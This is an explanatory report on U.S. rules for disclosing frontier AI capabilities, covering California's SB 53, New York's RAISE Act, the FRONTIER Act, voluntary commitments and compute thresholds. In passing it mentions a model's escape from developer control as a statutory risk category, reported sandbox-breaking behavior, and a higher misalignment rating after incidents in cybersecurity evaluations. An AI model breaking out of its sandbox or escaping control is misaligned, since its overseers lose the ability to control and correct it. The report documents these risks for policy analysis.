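# U.S. policy on disclosing the capabilities of frontier AI systems

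## What frontier AI capabilities are and who gets to know about them

Frontier AI models are the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers test and use each model in-house before release, so they usually know what it can do before anyone else does. Since 2023, U.S. governments have used statutes, executive orders and voluntary agreements to try to get some of that knowledge to the public, officials and outside auditors. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted one binding disclosure statute, and Congress had enacted none.

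California's legislature first passed SB 1047, which placed duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors, and included a "kill switch" for shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a working group, which published its recommendations in June 2025. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, follows those recommendations. Analysts at the California State Assembly described it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and centered on transparency. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a similar pattern more widely, finding that the most burdensome state bills failed and that those that became law were modest and close to what the industry already did.

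SB 53 also supplies the working definitions. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties. The law uses computing power as a proxy for ability, but the operation count does not measure what the finished model can do.

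### Capability, risk, safeguards and procedures

A *capability* is something a model can do when a competent user prompts it and gives it tools, whether or not the commercial product lets customers see it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, measures one cybersecurity capability by testing whether its models can rediscover 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company's Mythos 5.2 model rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for its Opus 5.5 model with safeguards disabled.

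*Risk* is the chance that a capability ends in harm, and it depends on much besides the model: who can reach it, what those people could manage without it, how strong their targets' defenses are. The California statute, in AGORA's copy, has a high bar for *catastrophic* risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

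- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct amounting to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Explaining textbook chemistry is therefore a capability, but it does not add to a model's catastrophic risk under the statute.

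Risk estimates can also change for reasons other than a model's abilities. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its own report on the models' tests, abilities and safeguards, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

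*Safeguards* are the barriers between a capability and a user. According to Anthropic's card, Fable and Mythos are the same model with the same weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Fable is open to everyone and has extra filters. Help Net Security reports that in the newer 5.2 version, those filters block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, and another Claude model answers the blocked requests. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic gives it only to organizations it has vetted. A customer who tested only Fable could conclude that the model was poor at writing exploits, when in fact the filters were blocking it. Anyone who got past the filters or stole the weights would not face that limit.

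*Procedures* are the developer's rules for itself. The main document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it sets capability thresholds, decides on release, uses outside assessors and protects its weights. Someone could read a whole framework without learning anything about a particular model. In SB 53's findings, legislators wrote of the public's need for "increased awareness of" frontier capabilities, but the law's duties concern frameworks, which are procedure, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. The public learns of a capability only to the extent that those summaries include it. Developers' own system cards can separate these subjects more clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate headings for capabilities, threat modeling and safeguards.

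### How a developer learns what a model can do

Anthropic has defined two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2, the higher threshold, if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. No government official set these thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses but lets the company decide what they are.

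Next the developer needs a test that bears on the threat. Developers can't test weapon-making directly, so they use tasks that draw on similar skills. For CB-2, Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos 5.1 included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether an engineered virus shell would package its contents. Other evaluations involved human participants. Anthropic did most of the testing itself, but outside evaluators tested versions of the model too, and Anthropic used their findings in its risk decisions. Developers also buy or commission tests. OpenAI had the security firm Irregular examine GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. No model solved any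 of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges.

The next step is elicitation, the attempt to bring out the model's best performance. Testers choose the prompts, tools and computing budget, and they may train the model further for the task. They also have to account for safeguards, because a refusal looks much like an inability. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for this purpose, and it specifies in its card whether each evaluation tested Mythos or the more restricted Fable. Even a careful test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a different setup.

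Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. In November 2026, AISI described even this result as the minimum of what the model could do.

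Finally, the developer compares the results with the threshold. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that it had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

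Comparing a model's test score with a capability threshold takes judgment. In a simulated covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic still classed the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people.

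The biology results for the next model, Mythos 5.2, leave similar room for judgment. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them from Anthropic's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants reported that they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged how novel its ideas were. The company decided that the CB-2 threshold had still not been crossed. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that nobody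 outside the company knows what score would have reversed it. His objection is fair because Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the test and judged the result.

Developers are supposed to act differently when a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. The model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports. OpenAI placed it at "Critical", a cybersecurity threshold in the company's own framework, and tightened the default limits on riskier requests. OpenAI says the new model is less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work. An ordinary customer judging only by the product would therefore think the model's cybersecurity capability had fallen, when it had risen.

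### Who receives a disclosure

The *public* gets only what the developer posts, which includes frameworks, system cards, and the transparency reports that SB 53 requires when a developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Rivals and would-be attackers read these too, which is one reason the statute allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Readers cannot demand the data behind a claim, but they can compare it with other published claims. Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's finding about how much Mythos 5.2 speeds up the company's own research with a report that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had published days earlier. METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argued that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not be confident of staying under its autonomy threshold.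 METR's figure was for a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in ability, so his objection is credible but not conclusive.

A government office can receive information that a company would not publish. Under the text in AGORA, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. Officials can also test models themselves, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does before release by agreement with developers.

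Governments also have the power to act on this knowledge. After AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, Engadget reports. In June 2026, the U.S. government went further, using an export control directive to block non-U.S. citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS.

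An *outside auditor* sees more than the public but has a narrow job. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares a developer's records with the developer's own framework and reports whether the company did what it promised, whereas an evaluator such as METR tests the model. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would require an annual compliance audit of large developers. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two lead sponsors, a redacted audit report would go to the public, the Under Secretary who would administer the law, the U.S. Attorney General and those state attorneys general who opt in. A compliance audit can catch a company that skipped a test only if the company's framework called for that test.

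*Employees* already know much about what frontier systems can do. A law can protect them when they share that knowledge. SB 53 does this for certain staff and exempts their reports from public records requests. An employee can reveal that a company ran a test and left the result out of its system card, an omission outside readers wouldn't know to ask about. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, but not in New York's RAISE Act.

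### U.S. measures from 2023 to December 2026

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). CSIS is the source for the other state measures.

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and in June 2026 he signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. Days later, Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill may change again before the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, takes it up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy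 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked (January 2025) |
| California SB 1047 | September 2024 | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force (since January 1, 2026) |
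| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Enacted but not yet in effect (January 1, 2027) |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Enacted |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending in June 2026 | Proposed |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Pending in June 2026 | Proposed |
| CAISI testing agreements with five developers | Latest three in 2026 | Voluntary |
| Executive order on federal reviews before release | June 2026 | Voluntary |
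| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | June 2026 | Proposed (discussion draft) |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Proposed |

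## What developers disclosed before the law required it

Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no U.S. statute required developers to publish what their frontier models could do. They published some of it anyway, partly because good test results help sell a product and partly because they had promised governments they would.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its uses, limits and training. System cards are usually longer. No rules beyond custom determined what either had to contain, so each developer decided what to include.

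The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, gives early examples of developers' disclosures in *AI System Disclosures*. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, its hardware, the computing power used to train it and the makeup of its training data from its technical report on the model. Meta described one model's training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources that excluded data from Meta's own products. BLOOMZ, a language model from the BigScience research project, came with a concise model card on its uses, limitations and training.

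These omissions mostly concern how a model was built, but they also make its test results harder to interpret. Without knowing what was in the training data, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a test problem or had already seen the answer.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms and scores all 16 signatories.

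Three of the commitments directly concern capabilities. The companies promised to conduct red-teaming, in which staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They promised to share information about dangerous or emerging capabilities with governments and one another. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, which uses were appropriate, and the results of safety tests.

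The July text covered only models more powerful overall than every model then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so it also applied to companies behind the frontier. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House set up no system for monitoring compliance, and breaking a promise carried no penalty. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

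Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that followed the original wording, then scored each signatory using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the full team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%.

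All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces. They did much worse on commitments with less commercial appeal. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to their models. Only these two companies' red-teaming covered every risk area in the commitments. Even OpenAI failed the indicators for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses.

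The 53% average is only a rough measure of whether companies kept their word. A zero meant the researchers had found too little public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Fourteen companies got full marks on watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models to watermark. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Every signatory advertised its models' abilities, but each had a commercial reason to do so, so this is weak evidence that the promise worked.

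### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks

The British and South Korean governments announced another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and CSIS now counts 20. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the promise to report capabilities and limitations publicly. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

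In that framework, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It checks whether each model has crossed a threshold or is close to doing so. It promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risk below the threshold. The thresholds may be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. A company could therefore comply without saying which capabilities it considers dangerous.

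The Seoul text also has a broad exception allowing companies to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", though they should share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. In practice, each company decides what falls under the exception. Companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The text includes no penalties and no body to check compliance. CSIS considers it among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and thinks it reflects the industry's preference for flexible rules that leave decisions to each company.

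Some companies had safety frameworks before the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The research organization GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published three editions, which score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The first, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was meant as a baseline for judging whether companies became more or less open.

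| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources, gathered by the index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies; public sources for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. Companies could use their reports to publish previously undisclosed information, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

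The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new, only 9 were unchanged, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points.

Participation provides clearer evidence that companies had become less willing to disclose. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers contacted sent in reports, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). In 2025, only 7 of 23 did. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. Wan and colleagues report that one company said it was not an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that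 sell to businesses, and another said it was too busy, but they don't say which company gave which reason. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

A company's total score is a poor measure of how well it discloses capabilities, because only four of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition address them directly. Another five concern risks, and most of the rest cover matters such as training data, energy use, customers and terms of use. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while OpenAI scored 35, Google 41, and Anthropic either 43 or 46 (the paper gives both figures). IBM put the full cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only $10 million. Its openness shows that detailed disclosure is possible, but not that a company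 spending far more to compete at the frontier would choose it.

The individual indicators are more useful here. These are the 2025 results for the ones closest to capabilities and risk:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability test results, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the capability tests | 0 |
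| Results of pre-release risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |

Almost every company published capability scores, but outsiders could rarely repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much of the test material was in its model's training data.

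Developers disclosed less about risks than about capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their flagship models for risks before release and published the results when the models came out. Google (Gemini 2.5), Meta (Llama 4) and xAI (Grok 3) failed this indicator, which a developer could do by publishing late, publishing too little or publishing nothing. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers report more on capabilities because capability scores help market a model, whereas documenting risks could expose a company to liability and lawsuits.

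The index is also a partial check on the Seoul commitments. Mistral and xAI had both signed them, and the deadline for publishing a framework was February 2025. When the index scored them later that year, neither company earned the point for disclosing risk thresholds. The index uses its own definition of a threshold, so a company could have published a framework and still not earned the point. But readers could not find in either company's documents the levels of risk that would trigger extra tests or stop a release.

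Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power their final training runs used. The laws that followed define a frontier model by that quantity, so for most of the companies in the index, outsiders could only estimate whether a model passed the legal threshold.

Some companies disclosed more when researchers asked them directly. After the team sent companies their initial scores in 2025, the companies' corrections, clarifications and new information raised the average score by almost 10 points. Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing by the end of 2024 showing that they protected their model weights. In the 2025 index, which covers a different set of companies, 8 of 13 described their protections, some for the first time because the researchers had asked. The two studies are not fully independent,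 because they use similar methods and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

The latest edition, from December 2025, covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so it describes what they disclosed before SB 53 took effect.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0

Voluntary promises can also be withdrawn. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This commitment was the most important part of the policy for outsiders because it tied what the company learned about a model to what it would do next.

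Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". In an article headlined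 *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the publication Transformer treated the change as a turning point for the whole industry.

Karnofsky reasonably defends Anthropic against the charge that it broke its own rules, since those rules allowed for revision. But his defense also confirms that neither the public nor a government could ever count on the pause. He cites the lack of similar commitments from competitors, which Anthropic could not control and which was always likely in a competitive industry.

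The new version did not cut disclosure in the same way. It provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules on publication, redaction and outside review. Readers of those reports may learn a good deal about the capabilities of Anthropic's models, but they have less assurance about how the company will respond.

Anthropic made the change openly. Its website has earlier versions of the policy and, for most revisions, a marked-up copy showing what changed. The company issued four more revisions between April 2 and July 8, 2026.

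## Which models and developers the rules cover

New York and Illinois, like California, set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this figure matches the one in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act.

### Counting to 10^26

The count of computing operations includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well), and any other material modification. The same wording appears in SB 53, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of original training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is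 therefore a frontier model, although neither stage alone would make it one. The definitions don't mention abandoned runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

A common estimate of training compute needs only two numbers, the model's parameters and the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

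Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports that the largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by 6 gives 3.79 × 10^25 operations, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. That is a little over a third of the 10^26 operations that would have made it a frontier model. With the same data, Meta would have needed about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach that threshold.

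Analysts can also estimate training compute from hardware use. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta reported using 38% to 43% of their capacity, which lowers the total to between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25. Someone who knew the chip hours but guessed the utilization badly could put this model on the wrong side of the threshold.

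Most leading developers publish neither set of numbers, so outsiders must estimate them. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and that xAI's Grok 3, from 2025, took several times 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

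### How big the company must be

New York and Illinois also share California's size test for a large frontier developer, which is annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates.

New York's legislature originally chose a test based on cost. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and a model counted as a frontier model only if its computing had cost more than $100 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version follows California's definition instead. Dropping the cost test widens the law's reach over time, because falling chip prices will eventually bring the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations below $100 million.

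The two upper tiers of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) each set thresholds for both revenue and spending on AI development, measured over the preceding 36 months and checked again on the first of every month. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that meeting a threshold for either revenue or research spending should be enough. Anthropic has since shared a draft bill based on the framework with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft.

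Suppose a company has trained one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It earned $300 million last year, all of it from AI, and $450 million over the past 36 months. It spent $1.2 billion on AI research and development last year and $2.5 billion over the 36 months.

| Rule | Size test | Does the company meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | No |
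| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion, over 36 months | No |
| Anthropic's proposal: covered developer | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or AI research and development spending above $1 billion a year | Yes, because of its spending |

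In all three states this company would still be a frontier developer, so it would have to publish a basic transparency report but not a frontier AI framework. The FRONTIER Act would also require the framework and an annual audit. If the company had trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations, neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would cover it. Anthropic's proposal would, because its compute threshold is 10^25 operations.

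The choice between "and" and "or" matters most for a laboratory with investors but no product. A company could spend $6 billion on frontier models over three years, sell nothing, and not count as large under any of the state laws or the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's test would cover it, which is better if the purpose is to learn about dangerous capabilities, because a model can be dangerous even when its developer has no customers.

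By contrast, the House's earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, has a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A small company with a very large model could therefore fall outside that category.

Counting affiliates prevents a parent company with high revenue from avoiding the revenue test by housing its AI work in a subsidiary with none. If a conglomerate with $50 billion in revenue bought the hypothetical company, the combined group would easily meet the states' test. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates, but it defines them as entities linked by control "through an intermediary", whereas the state laws cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the federal definition excludes a parent that owns the developer directly. This looks like a drafting error,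 but it could move a company down a tier.

The bill counts money for security and evaluation as AI development spending, so a company that hires more safety testers moves closer to the tiers with stricter requirements. This spending is small compared with the cost of training, but counting it works against the bill's purpose.

### Hard cases

None of the U.S. laws described here would have required the Chinese company DeepSeek to disclose anything about its V3 or R1 models. DeepSeek reported that V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if only the active parameters are counted, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek then built R1, a model trained to reason at length, on top of V3, and reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on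 mathematics and coding.

Such cases should become more common as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If halving continued every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth of that in two years, or between a third and a twenty-eighth across the full range. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and skill at finding software flaws or planning laboratory work may not improve at the same rate.

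A fixed threshold can still be useful. If the largest models gain a dangerous ability first, their developers' disclosures give officials some warning before cheaper models catch up. The threshold is a much worse guide to who has the ability later. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

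In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DeepSeek did this with R1, using about 800,000 of its training examples to fine-tune existing models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. The statutory count of training compute includes the student's original training and its fine-tuning, but the definitions don't mention the teacher's training. A student can therefore gain much of a frontier model's skill while staying far below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

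New York's original bill counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from another frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The 2026 text has no such clause. Even a large frontier developer could therefore leave a distilled model out of its transparency reports, which are required only for frontier models.

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, removes the safeguards with a tiny amount of extra training and releases the result. The new version is probably a frontier model, since the count of operations includes the original run. Whether the start-up is a frontier developer depends on each law's wording. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power to train the model. The start-up used almost none, so it most likely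 has no duties in those states. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act lack that phrase and refer to training a frontier model with computing power that meets the definition, which leaves more room to argue that the original run counts against the start-up.

Companies that only use or host someone else's model are not frontier developers in New York, and neither are companies that build applications on top of one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. It would not have covered the start-up either, because removing safeguards takes far less computing than teaching a model new skills.

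New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, SB 53 has no such limit, and New York exempts universities doing academic research while California does not. Crowell & Moring conclude that the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would include nearly every major developer in the world. A Chinese company with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore have the same legal duties as OpenAI, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office or assets, and would also need evidence of how much computing the company had used.

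### A threshold that can only rise

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and send the legislature recommended changes, which would take effect only if the legislature passed them. New York's new AI office and the Illinois emergency management agency will also recommend updates in their annual reports.

The FRONTIER Act would let its regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce, raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

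There is a decent argument for letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it. If Crowell & Moring's figures are right, the 10^26 threshold will cover more than 200 models by 2030, many of them well behind the frontier. Raising it would spare their developers paperwork about abilities that were already well understood. Smaller companies would also know that an official can't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress.

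The bill directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. But if evaluators found in 2028 that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but not bring the model under the law. States might be unable to step in either, because the bill would prohibit them from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

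Authority to lower the threshold within fixed limits, for example to no less than 10^25, would fix most of this. The size tests would still protect small companies from the heavier duties.

### Regulating the company or the capability instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that rules apply to companies based on a measure such as their total spending on AI research and development, rather than on the characteristics of a single model. Much of what matters for safety depends on company practices, including how a developer protects its models' weights and what it does with models it hasn't released. A company-wide rule would also cover a developer's distilled and efficient models along with its largest one. Spending appears in financial records, which accountants already know how to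 check.

A spending trigger high enough to spare start-ups could miss a small company with a dangerous model. DeepSeek's efficiency suggests that a company following the leaders may not need to spend much to build one. The trigger could also burden a large company that spends billions on AI for advertising or warehouse robots but has no worrying model. The existing laws partly avoid this second problem by covering only large companies that have a frontier model, but that requirement has the flaws of the compute threshold.

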